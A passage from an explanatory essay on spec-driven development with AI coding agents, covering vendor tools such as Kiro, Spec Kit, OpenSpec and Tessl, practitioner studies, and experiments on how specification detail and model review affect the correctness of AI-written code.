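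Lafeldt could find the mistake because Breunig had described the same behaviour twice. With the tests alone, rounding down would have looked deliberate. The disagreement between the two descriptions showed that something was wrong but not which one to change, so a person still had to decide how the library should round.

Examples also cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends adding property-based tests, which check a general rule on thousands of random inputs. Its example test sorts random lists and checks that each item is no larger than the next. The function from the first section that always returns an empty list would pass this test. It would fail both of the ordinary examples on the same page, which give specific inputs and their expected results. A client does better with both kinds of test, since each can catch faulty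 programs that the other misses.

Breunig considers writing the tests by far the hardest part of such a project, and says many developers borrow them. When Anthropic's agents wrote their C compiler, they used existing test suites and compared results with GCC. Vercel, a web-hosting company, collected tests for its own version of bash, a program that runs typed commands, but users kept finding bugs that the tests had missed. Breunig concluded in early 2026 that developers with agents and many tests can quickly build much of a complex program but can't finish it that way. Better agents can probably get further now, but users will still find cases that nobody thought to test.

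A test suite also helps only if builders have to pass it. Gonzalez points out that YAML, a widely used format for configuration files, has an extremely detailed specification and a conformance suite, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully follow the specification. The whenwords prompt addresses this by requiring every test to pass before the work is finished.

Symphony has no shared tests that an agent can run. Its specification describes in prose what the tests should cover, and each builder has to write them. An agent that misreads a sentence may then make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. Shared tests would be harder to supply than they were for whenwords, because they would need a simulated task board and a simulated coding agent.

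OpenAI doesn't require any test that involves completing a real task. It only recommends a trial with a real Linear account, so a version of Symphony could pass every required test without doing any work. Gonzalez's request for an empty repository would be a useful test to add, much like the FBI's made-up investigations.

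## Spec-driven development tools as sold and as used

OpenAI's engineers could correct Symphony's specification by comparing it with versions that already worked. Developers who want something new usually start with much less, perhaps a sentence about a feature. Since 2025, several companies have offered tools that turn such a sentence into Markdown documents that a coding agent uses to write the program.

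In *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide that favours the method, Piskala (2026) describes a developer who tells an agent to add photo sharing to an app. The agent has to guess the accepted formats, the file size limit and the permissions. Piskala's improved version allows JPEG and PNG photos up to 10 megabytes, limits their dimensions, specifies where to store them and lets only the uploader delete them. Piskala thinks this gives the agent enough information to produce what the developer intended. But the improved version still doesn't specify who may see the photos, which is the main question about a sharing feature.

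### How the tools work

Kiro is Amazon's coding program. When a developer describes a feature, Kiro's agent writes requirements, a technical design and a list of tasks in three separate files, according to Kiro's *Concepts*. The developer can correct each file before approving the next phase. The agent then works through the tasks, which refer back to numbered requirements.

Kiro's requirements follow a fixed pattern that makes the writer name both a trigger and the system's response. In an example from Kiro's documentation, when a user submits a form with invalid data, the system shall display errors next to the relevant fields. The documentation calls such requirements "unambiguous and easy to understand", but the example doesn't define invalid data, so one programmer might reject a telephone number with spaces in it while another might accept it.

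Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub, adds similar steps to coding agents that developers already use. The developer first sets out a "constitution", a list of principles for the agent to apply to every change. Separate commands then produce a specification, a technical plan and a task list, and the agent writes the code one task at a time.

OpenSpec, from Fission AI, separates the description of a system from the changes to it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, explain that it keeps one specification for each capability, such as logging in or sending an invoice. For each change, it creates new specifications alongside a proposal, a design and a task list. When the change is complete, OpenSpec merges the new specifications into the lasting ones and archives the originals.

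Tessl, a London start-up, went furthest with its Tessl Framework. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes a test version in which each specification corresponded to one code file. Each code file began with a comment containing an instruction not to edit it. To change the program's behaviour, developers edited the specification and ran a command to regenerate the file.

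| Tool | Maker | Documents | After the code is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Amazon | Requirements, design, tasks | Developers update one specification per feature |
| Spec Kit | GitHub | Constitution, specification, plan, tasks | Each team decides whether to keep updating the specification |
| OpenSpec | Fission AI | Proposal, change specifications, design, tasks | OpenSpec updates the lasting specification and archives the change |
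| Tessl Framework (paused) | Tessl | Specification with links to tests | Developers edit the specification and regenerate the code |

### Three levels of spec-driven development

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, found that people were using "spec-driven development" for three different practices:

- spec-first: developers write a specification before the code and use it for the task at hand
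- spec-anchored: they also keep the specification afterwards and edit it whenever the feature changes
- spec-as-source: they edit only the specification and never touch the code

Spec-first development needs only the weak form of the belief, because a developer who dislikes the result can change the code. Spec-as-source comes much closer to the strong form, because if the specification leaves out something important, people have to find wording that makes the agent supply it.

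Böckeler classed Kiro as mostly spec-first in 2025. GitHub spoke of living specifications for Spec Kit, but she thought it was mostly spec-first too, because it started a new branch of the project for every specification. This suggested that each specification would last only as long as a single change. Agarwal and colleagues report clearer statements from the makers since then: Kiro's documentation prescribes a lasting specification for each feature, and GitHub explained in June 2026 that Spec Kit's users could choose whether to keep theirs.

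*Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* (Zhang and Xia, 2026) describes a spec-anchored method that Thoughtworks' own IT teams use. Its example is a program that bills customers for using an AI model. A customer has a monthly allowance of 100,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), has used 90,000 and then uses 30,000 more. The allowance covers the first 10,000, and the other 20,000 cost 20 cents at one cent per thousand. If the program gets this wrong, developers must "fix the prompt first" and then the code. If they have only tidied the code, they run a command that updates the prompt to match.

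The worked figure is useful because a product manager can check it without reading any code. The rule is harder to keep because developers have to follow it even when a customer has just received a wrong bill and wants it corrected at once.

Piskala points out that spec-as-source is already routine in the car industry, where engineers generate control code from Simulink models and nobody edits the code by hand. Those models have an exact meaning, and the code they produce is embedded software, a field where model-driven tools also lasted. The example is therefore weak evidence that spec-as-source would work for a mortgage business described in English.

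### What the makers promise and what they offer now

GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* promises that "specifications become executable, directly generating working implementations". OMG made much the same promise for UML models when it called code generation another level of compilation. But GitHub acknowledges that its method relies heavily on advanced AI models to interpret the specification, whereas a compiler needs no AI model.

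Kiro's makers promise documents that keep the product's requirements and technical details aligned. They have added several features since Böckeler tried it. According to Kiro's documentation, Quick Spec writes all three files in one pass without waiting for approval, and Analyze Requirements looks for inconsistencies, ambiguities and gaps before design begins. Quick Spec saves time by removing the points where a person would have noticed a wrong assumption. Analyze Requirements would hardly be necessary if the fixed pattern made requirements unambiguous.

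Kiro now has a separate procedure for bugs. Its *New spec types* explains that Kiro generates property-based tests to show that the bug exists, that the fix removes it and that other behaviour stays the same. These tests are a better safeguard than more prose, provided they describe the right behaviour.

Tessl's founder, Guy Podjarny (2025), wrote in *Announcing Tessl's Products to Unlock the Power of Agents* that the company's Framework "keeps agents on rails" and would make it clear when an agent had misunderstood a requirement. The Framework was then available only to invited testers. About ten weeks later, according to Tessl's *CLI Changelog*, the company paused work on it and removed it from the product. Tessl said it wanted to concentrate on its registry of reusable information for agents.

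Tessl now helps developers share and test "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents, and sells code review and scheduled agent runs. Its registry has also carried the company's own *Spec-driven development*, an add-on for maintaining Markdown specifications with links to tests. Podjarny gave a 2026 talk called *Skills are the new Code*, a year after Grove made much the same claim about specifications.

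Tessl did not say that the Framework had failed, and may have dropped it for other reasons. But the Framework was the only tool in Böckeler's comparison to attempt spec-as-source, and it never got beyond a closed trial, so there is little experience from which to judge whether spec-as-source works for ordinary business software.

Some researchers promise more than the vendors do. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) argues that specifications can turn AI generation into "deterministic, auditable engineering". In Alenezi's model, an agent may propose any program, and automatic checks reject those that violate the specification. The checks may produce the same result every time, but very different programs can pass them, as the web applications built by Simula's four companies showed.

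### Böckeler's trials in September 2025

Böckeler first asked Kiro to fix a small bug. It produced four user stories, which are short statements of what somebody wants and why, with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. Böckeler thought the procedure far too heavy for the job. In one story, a developer wanted a function to handle edge cases "gracefully". This adds very little precision, because a function that receives an unexpected value could skip it, report it or stop, and a programmer might call any of these graceful.

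Kiro's newer procedure for bugs only partly addresses this complaint. Kiro's *Bugfix Specs* recommends it for complex bugs and for code where breaking something else would cause serious problems. A developer with a small bug may still be better off describing it to an agent in a sentence.

Böckeler tried using Spec Kit to build a medium-sized feature, a window summarising information from an existing dashboard. The tool created eight files for it, many of them repetitive. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote. She never finished the feature, and thought she could have built it by ordinary prompting in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output.

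The files didn't keep the agent under control either. While planning, it wrote notes on the classes already in the code, then treated the notes as a request for new classes and wrote all the classes again. At other times it took instructions too far, including one of the principles in the constitution. The notes contained what the agent needed, much as the documents in Naur's compiler case described the facilities that group B overlooked.

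Böckeler had the Tessl Framework write a specification from an existing JavaScript file, then generated code from that specification several times. The code varied between runs, even though the specification covered only one file. She made the wording more and more specific to get more consistent results, which reminded her how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification.

The variation matters most when people regenerate code that others already use. If the specification doesn't mention something those users rely on, the next version may change it even though nobody asked.

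### The comparison with model-driven development

Tessl reminded Böckeler of several model-driven projects she had worked on early in her career. Her teams wrote models in UML or in small text languages, and built their own generators to turn these into code. She thinks model-driven development never became widespread for business applications because the models were at an awkward level of abstraction and created too much overhead.

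Language models remove part of that overhead. Developers can write in English without learning a modelling language, and nobody has to build a generator, which had become a project of its own on the Dutch mortgage project. But the old generators filled the same gap in the same way every time, and because modelling languages had strict rules, software could help developers make their models valid, complete and consistent. Böckeler feared that spec-as-source might combine the drawbacks of both approaches, "Inflexibility and non-determinism".

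Her second fear has better support than her first, because she saw code vary between runs. The inflexibility of the mortgage project came from modelling rules and a generator that could not handle an unusual kind of navigation, which a developer can now describe to a coding agent. Inflexibility might return in another form if a team has to revise a dozen linked documents before changing one screen. Kiro's check for ambiguities and gaps also restores some of the help that modelling tools gave, though it relies on an AI model's judgement instead of fixed rules.

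These were brief trials by one experienced developer, and the tools and the models behind them have improved a great deal since. Böckeler herself often writes some form of specification before using an agent and considers the practice valuable in many situations.

### What developers put in their specifications

A year later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google published a much larger study. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released their own spec-driven tools. They also analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, of which 99 proved relevant, and collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories.

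Many of those repositories held homework or abandoned experiments, so the researchers concentrated on 266 that had at least ten stars from other users and at least ten recorded changes to their specifications. Thirteen of these used Kiro, which the researchers had to search for separately because it names its files differently. OpenSpec accounted for 78.4 per cent of the files in this sample, so the figures describe its users better than those of other tools.

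The makers of these tools generally want a specification to describe what the software should do and a separate document to describe how to build it. The makers of OpenSpec and Spec Kit explicitly tell users to keep the two apart. The researchers had an AI model classify 1,000 specifications from the sample, and estimated that 77.6 per cent contained implementation detail. In 58.2 per cent, it filled at least a section. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail named particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions.

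Developers had reasons for including implementation detail. One interviewee's team specified how to build something when they thought the AI had "very low capability of doing it". Another supplied the error codes of internal systems, which an agent could not have guessed. The researchers also suggest that people may be unable to separate requirements from design because they work them out together, as Swartout and Balzer had argued. Templates also matter, since the amount of implementation detail varied widely between tools.

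Details in a specification that help an agent at first can mislead it later. If a programmer renames a function without changing what it does, a specification that uses the old name becomes wrong. Agarwal and colleagues infer that detailed specifications go out of date sooner. Their reasoning is sound, but none of their interviewees mentioned this problem and the study did not measure it.

Few practitioners used the method for everything. They often skipped it for small tasks, bug fixes and one-off scripts, and an estimated 82 per cent of the specifications in the sample described new features. One interviewee said of urgent repairs that "there is no time for spec-driven development". If such a repair changes how the program behaves, the specification will still describe the old behaviour.

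### Who reads and revises them

In the sample, 81.5 per cent of specification files had only one recorded commit, so their history showed no later edits. OpenSpec's archiving, rather than neglect, explains most of this. More than half the files were archived changes, which are records of finished work, and the researchers' method lost any history from before OpenSpec moved them to the archive. Among the specifications that OpenSpec users are supposed to keep current, 47.4 per cent had one commit and 30.2 per cent had three or more. Some of those with one commit may describe features that never changed.

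Of the files with a recorded history, 98.3 per cent had only one author. Bots had written 68.5 per cent of the comments attached to particular lines, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. Colleagues may have discussed the documents in meetings or chat, which the researchers could not see. The recorded author may also have only saved the file, since agents drafted most of the interviewees' specifications.

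Of the participants interviewed, seven reviewed specifications in full, seven skimmed or read parts of them, and five left most of the review to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people took part in the review. Most participants then checked the code mainly with agent-written tests. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, but here one agent may write the specification, the code and the tests. The researchers warn that a single misunderstanding can then appear in all three.

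Most participants said that specifications and code had diverged. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two causes with the example of a session that should expire after 30 minutes. The code is wrong if the agent makes it 60, but the specification is wrong if the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code. An automatic comparison would report the same mismatch in both cases, so somebody would still have to remember what the team had decided. One toolmaker also said that a command for checking code against its specification worked only about half the time.

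### What practitioners gained

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable. Users described better code, less rework and longer tasks with less supervision. Toolmakers emphasized memory more, because an agent with a stored specification doesn't have to start "from zero every time".

That is a strong majority, but the participants had volunteered to discuss a method they used, and some had built tools for it. Models also improved quickly over the same period. Participants could not tell how much of the benefit came from specifications, and one thought it came largely from better models. A team on Reddit found that the method used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code".

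Some interviewees benefited before the agent wrote any code. The agent would ask questions and draft a specification, and they discovered what they had not yet decided by correcting the draft. One described asking "is that what I want?" while reading each draft. Others built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the method's benefit may come from making developers state their goals, in which case any habit of planning before delegating would work as well. This resembles Berry and Wing's explanation of why specifying first often succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing their suggestion by comparing agents that receive a specification with agents whose developers write one but withhold it.

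Benefits to whole teams were less common. In the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and other staff, people reported understanding one another better. A product owner told one participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing". Developers working only with other developers noticed less of a difference, and several who introduced the method on their own met resistance from colleagues. The person who writes a specification does the extra work up front, while the benefit may go to whoever maintains the program a year later.

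Participants using the method also spent more tokens and time on planning, hoping to reduce rework. Several users found agents' long specifications tiring to read, and one complained that planning consumed 80 per cent of the tokens. FINANCE's managers had likewise found that handing over the programming left their own staff with more to specify, explain and check.

### Agents and outsourced developers

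In the essay on Symphony, Gabriella Gonzalez directly compares agents to outsourcing and doubts that they can be its next generation, because specifying the work may take as much effort as doing it. The complaints about planning give this doubt some support, but 18 people who found agents more reliable evidently thought the effort worthwhile.

Neither Böckeler nor Agarwal and colleagues studied contractors, so a closer comparison has to pair their findings with those from projects such as FINANCE's. One similarity is the need for client-specific knowledge. The interviewees who wrote internal error codes, business rules and team conventions into their specifications were doing what Dibbern and colleagues call knowledge substitution. This has the same limit for an agent as for a programmer in India, because nobody can write down a rule that everyone has forgotten.

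Agents and contractors differ in what they retain. FINANCE's cheapest project benefited from a contractor's project leader who had learned the firm's systems on an earlier job. An agent that begins each session without such knowledge depends on files, so gaps and outdated statements in those files may do more harm. But a team can give the same files to any number of agents, whereas FINANCE had to repeat its teaching for each new programmer.

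Revision is also easier with an agent. SAIC and the FBI needed arbitration to decide which deficiencies were faults and which were changes. A developer who dislikes an agent's work can correct the specification and run the agent again, without settling whose mistake it was. But if the program fails, the developer has nobody to claim against, since, as one interviewee said, "there's no way to, like, hold an AI accountable".

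The most useful difference may be how quickly a client can find out what the other side has understood. FINANCE's managers had to ask programmers to explain the material back to them. An agent can draft a specification in minutes that serves a similar purpose, provided the client reads it.

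## Experiments on whether fuller specifications give more correct AI-written code

Practitioners who praised spec-driven development could not tell how much of the improvement came from their specifications and how much from better models. An experiment can separate the two by giving the same model the same task, specified in more detail or less. Whether the extra detail helps depends on which errors occur without it.

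Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to write a program that suggests meeting times. If the specification doesn't mention the lunch break and the program offers 12:30, a requirement was missing. If the specification rules out meetings before nine and the program offers 8:30, the agent ignored a requirement. If the specification says the office closes at six when it closes at five, and the program offers 5:30, the agent followed a mistaken requirement. More detail can prevent the lunch-break error, but it can't make an agent follow requirements it has already read, and it gives the writer more chances to get something wrong.

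### The same requirements in five forms

In *LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering* (May 2026), Feng, Chen and colleagues asked five language models to write the business logic for three existing systems. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Nano, Qwen 3 Coder and Llama 3.2 3B.

Every version of the input set out the requirements, either in ordinary prose or in Gherkin, a format that describes behaviour through examples. A Gherkin scenario might read, "Given a group with no free places, when someone tries to join, then the program refuses." Some versions added a domain model, which is a class diagram in text form. Others added signatures, the exact names and inputs of the functions that a tool, either Umple or Ecore, had generated from the domain model.

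Each language model wrote ten programs for each version, every one in a single attempt, without running the code or seeing any errors. The researchers then ran 119 to 134 tests on every program. The table gives the average percentage of tests that Claude's programs passed, with the standard deviation across the ten.

| Input | Symboleo (Umple) | Symboleo (Ecore) | CheECSEManager (Umple) | CheECSEManager (Ecore) | MeetingGroups (Umple) | MeetingGroups (Ecore) |
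|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 47.9 ± 41.2 | 43.5 ± 3.0 | 16.8 ± 1.7 | 81.6 ± 0.0 | 31.9 ± 4.8 |
| Prose and domain model | 79.9 ± 0.0 | 79.9 ± 0.0 | 73.0 ± 3.9 | 53.2 ± 31.8 | 82.2 ± 6.4 | 82.4 ± 3.0 |
| Prose and signatures | 79.9 ± 0.0 | 79.9 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 0.0 | 67.1 ± 4.0 | 85.0 ± 2.8 | 78.8 ± 3.9 |
| Gherkin and domain model | 99.1 ± 2.9 | 81.7 ± 6.1 | 25.7 ± 7.6 | 26.0 ± 18.7 | 83.4 ± 6.2 | 84.2 ± 0.9 |
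| Gherkin and signatures | 79.9 ± 0.0 | 79.9 ± 0.0 | 79.2 ± 0.3 | 28.2 ± 19.9 | 84.6 ± 0.7 | 79.8 ± 0.9 |

Adding a domain model or signatures to the prose raised Claude's average in every column, sometimes by a lot. But the prose already contained all the essential requirements, and the additions mainly described the existing code and how to call it. Across the whole study, 49 per cent of errors were calls to functions that did not exist, 20 per cent were mismatched data types, and 11.5 per cent were ignored constraints. Ordinary checking software can find the first two kinds, and a coding agent that runs its own code would probably fix most of them.

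Gherkin versions scored on average 6.8 per cent lower than prose versions with the same kind of addition, though they scored higher in 14 of 30 comparisons. On CheECSEManager with Umple, Claude did worse with Gherkin and a domain model than with prose alone, and the researchers could not explain why. The study is therefore better evidence for giving a model accurate information about existing code than for writing requirements in a structured format.

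Programs also varied widely across the ten runs, even though the specification stayed the same. With prose alone, the Ecore version of Symboleo averaged 47.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 41.2. Ten runs would give these figures if six programs passed 107 of the 134 tests and four passed none. Feng and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat a mistake throughout a program, so one wrong function name can cause many tests to fail. They saw similar variation after setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

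In six of the ten cells for Symboleo, every run passed 107 tests (79.9 per cent). These programs may have differed in other ways, but they were probably failing the same 27 tests, much as the programs by Knight and Leveson's students failed together. OpenAI's engineers looked for ambiguities in Symphony's specification by comparing versions built from it, and *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the same method. The Symboleo results complicate this method, because some of Claude's programs probably differed only through a slip over a name, and others agreed while failing.

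### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) included a control group with no written specification. All 72 participants had studied requirements engineering, and each used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write one of two small Python programs. One was a function for suggesting meeting times within "typical working hours", a phrase that leaves the programmer or the model to choose the hours.

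A third of the participants began prompting without writing a specification. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest used a longer template that also covered what must always be true, what the program must never do, how to treat unusual cases and how to choose between equally valid answers. On average, the programs failed 21.5 of 33 hidden tests without a specification, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the long one.

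The long template seems to have helped people notice requirements that the task description left out. But its headings closely matched the categories the researchers used to sort their tests, so it also hinted at what the tests would cover. The long template had a clear advantage in a simple comparison of the three groups, but in a model that adjusted for the task, that advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

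Agarwal and colleagues wondered whether writing a specification helps developers even if the agent never reads it. Among participants who used a template, the 35 who reused more of it in their prompts averaged 14.1 failures, compared with 19.5 for the other 13. That difference was not significant after adjustment either, so the question remains open.

The templates also changed people's confidence. Participants without a specification overestimated their programs' pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated it by about 22. Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration, but the two errors were about the same size, although underestimating is safer.

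*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, August 2026) examined 718 prompts that developers had typed to coding agents. Of these, 88 per cent contained little beyond the bug to fix or the feature to add, compared with 7 per cent of the problems in two standard benchmarks. The researchers then cut down and reworded 381 benchmark problems to resemble the developers' prompts, without changing the underlying task. The average solve rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points. The strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9 to 45.9 per cent.

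The researchers also restored one kind of information at a time. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by about 8 points, and explaining why someone wanted a feature raised it by up to 7. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the computer it occurred on made the prompt longer without measurable benefit. An agent can often work those out by running the code, but it can't learn what the user wants that way.

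*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) challenges the toolmakers' advice to keep design out of the specification. The researchers took finished programs, derived several kinds of specification from each, and had models rebuild the programs without seeing the originals. In October 2026, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B.

On the SDDBench benchmark, the models passed 29.0 per cent of the tests with only a brief description of the task. Specifications of outward behaviour raised this by at most 9.4 points. Skeletons, which list the program's functions and what each must guarantee but leave out the code inside them, gave the best results, at 74.2 per cent. On SCBench, skeletons raised the pass rate from 71.7 to 89.2 per cent.

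The researchers think this happens because the number of tests a client needs depends on the program's internal design, which the agent normally chooses. They construct a case with two possible designs, each allowing 2^d programs, of which only one is correct. Under one design, each test eliminates only one wrong program, so the client needs 2^d − 1 tests. Under the other, each test eliminates half of the remaining programs, so d tests are enough. If d is 10, the client needs either 1,023 tests or 10, and can't tell which without knowing the design.

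This gives some support to developers who fill their specifications with implementation detail. But Golatkar and colleagues derived their skeletons from working programs. A client who wants something new would have to design it first, and might choose a bad design.

Careful writers also leave requirements out. The prompts in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, were written from scratch and reviewed, yet *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of them as underspecified. In two of these 29 tasks, every program examined passed the official tests but failed a new one, because the new test enforced one of two reasonable readings of the prompt and the programs had followed the other.

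### Whether agents ask

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it, but *AM-Bench* (October 2026) suggests that agents seldom do. In the study, agents asked for clarification 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the time with most harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 26.6 per cent of the time with one, NullClaw.

The same study estimates that giving agents the information they asked for would raise success by about 15 percentage points where the goal was unclear. The answers would do much less to prevent constraint violations. Agents succeeded far less often when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, and clarification left that gap almost unchanged at 33.6 points. An agent can at least see from an ambiguous constraint that there is something to ask about.

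In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to ask questions before building anything. They adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and questioned a client simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the complete requirements. The agent then continued from that conversation in two separate runs, building the software in one and answering questions about what the client wanted in the other.

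| Model (October 2026) | Tasks passing every test | Score on questions about requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |

The lowest of the nine models passed 39 per cent of the tasks. The two columns measure different things, so they don't show that Astra understood most of the requirements and then failed to implement them. Each task had about five questions. If Astra had an independent 87.5 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, it would get all five right on only 51 per cent of tasks. Many of its 33 failures could therefore each have come from misunderstanding a single requirement.

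Astra may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to identify the requirements in the original conversations between clients and freelancers. The simulated client was unusually helpful, because it had every answer, another AI agent checked its replies, and its requirements never changed. In the real conversations where further requirements emerged after the initial request, about 31 per cent of those requirements came up after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may not have known about them any earlier.

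### Requirements that agents ignored

An agent can be told every requirement and still not act on all of them. In *SWE-INTERACT*, a benchmark from June 2026, a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, then gradually reveals the other requirements and criticises the agent's work. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as when they received the same requirements all at once. Agents rarely failed only because they hadn't obtained the information they needed. They also forgot requirements, introduced bugs and had trouble keeping their programs correct as feedback accumulated.

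Pass rates also fell, especially for the smaller models, when Golatkar and colleagues added correct but overly detailed statements to their best skeletons. A prompt only influences an agent's output, and the researchers note that the agent may still violate something stated there. If the agent discarded every program that broke a requirement, adding true requirements would on average bring it closer to the right program, because each one can only shrink the set of permitted programs. Since it doesn't, a stronger specification can make the agent less likely to deliver a program that satisfies that specification.

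### When the agent writes the specification

Benchmarks provide little evidence about mistaken requirements because their tests are based on the assumption that the full set of requirements is correct. The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents write the specifications themselves.

*SWE-Proof* (September 2026) tested AI agents on real problem reports from existing software. The agents resolved 85.0 per cent of them without a formal specification, and did no better when they wrote one themselves and verified their code against it. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the agents resolved between 94.0 and 96.2 per cent, depending on the verification tool. Some of this gain came from seeing which functions needed attention, but most did not. The agents could write code and proofs well enough, but their own specifications held them back.

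A model that sees faulty code while writing a specification may write the fault into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026) examined cases where a verifier accepted an incorrect program because the specification was wrong. In more than half of them, the specification matched the faulty program instead of the written requirement. For GPT-5.5, the share was 82 per cent. Wrongly accepted programs were much rarer than failed verifications, but they are more dangerous because they look like successes. *VerusEval* (October 2026) reports that fewer than half of the model-written specifications that a verifier accepted were provably equivalent to the reference versions.

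Ordinary tests have the same weakness. Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a 2025 study that found that tests written by language models reflected the models' own typical errors, while human errors were more varied.

In practice, people often let the agent write the specification as well as the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a November study of student projects, found that agents had written the specifications in most of them. One student's prompt was simply "you can write the spec". Only 12 per cent of the specifications changed after implementation began, which suggests that few students went back to correct a misunderstanding, though professionals may work differently.

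### Models as judges of conformance

A team could ask a separate model to check whether the code matches the written requirements. Jin and Chen (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, using programs already known to be correct. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o recognised 52.4 per cent of the correct programs as meeting their descriptions. When it also had to explain its verdict and fix any fault, the share fell to 11.0 per cent.

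In March 2026 the same researchers published a larger study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, that paired each correct program with a faulty one. These are the error rates on HumanEval:

| Model | Rejected correct code: verdict only | Rejected correct code: with explanation and fix | Accepted faulty code: verdict only | Accepted faulty code: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
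| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

Asking a model for a fix seems to make it more likely to report a fault. In 14 per cent of the wrongful rejections, the model's main reason was a requirement that was not in the description. Some of these objections may have been reasonable, since short descriptions leave many details unspecified. The exact rates are also uncertain, because when asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study but about a quarter in 2026.

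The wording of the request makes a large difference. In the earlier study, Jin and Chen also asked GPT-4o to describe what the program should do, separately describe what the code did, and then compare the two. With this prompt, it recognised 85.4 per cent of the correct programs.

These models are all old now, and newer ones probably judge better. But in October, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) still found that a model checking code migrated from one database system to another changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero. The researchers also ran 216 pieces of migrated code against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. Where an original system exists, running both versions gives better evidence than a model's verdict.

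### Knowledge that a better model can supply

Comparisons between models suggest that ignored requirements and coding slips will become rarer, though no experiment here followed the same tasks over several years. On the *SWE-Clar* tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 57 per cent and the newer GPT-6 Astra passed 67 per cent. Detail can also make up for a weaker model. In the skeleton experiments, added detail raised the small GPT-5.6 Luna's score on SDDBench from 21.1 to 79.5 per cent, close to the best result of the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, people should need less of that kind of detail.

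The problem of missing requirements will shrink only where a model can learn or reasonably guess them. Zietsman planted bugs in short functions and had AI models review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a search that stopped one item too early, in every run. Rules from specialised fields were harder. In one function, Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the swap in all five runs and described the swapped figures as the official ones, while Gemini caught it every time. None of the four AI reviewers detected a violation of a medical coding rule about which diagnosis may come first.

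The tests were tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to make a point. An earlier round was just as informative because of an accident. The code comments stated the specialised rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove those comments to test what the model could detect without being given the rules.

Aviation and medical coding rules are public, so a later model may know them. But an agent needs a bank's files or staff to learn that the bank has decided to treat two companies as one customer. Agents could become much better at asking questions, which would help wherever someone can answer. They may also get better at noticing requirements that look odd. For example, an agent might ask whether the office really closes at six, but someone who works there would have to tell it that the doors lock at five.
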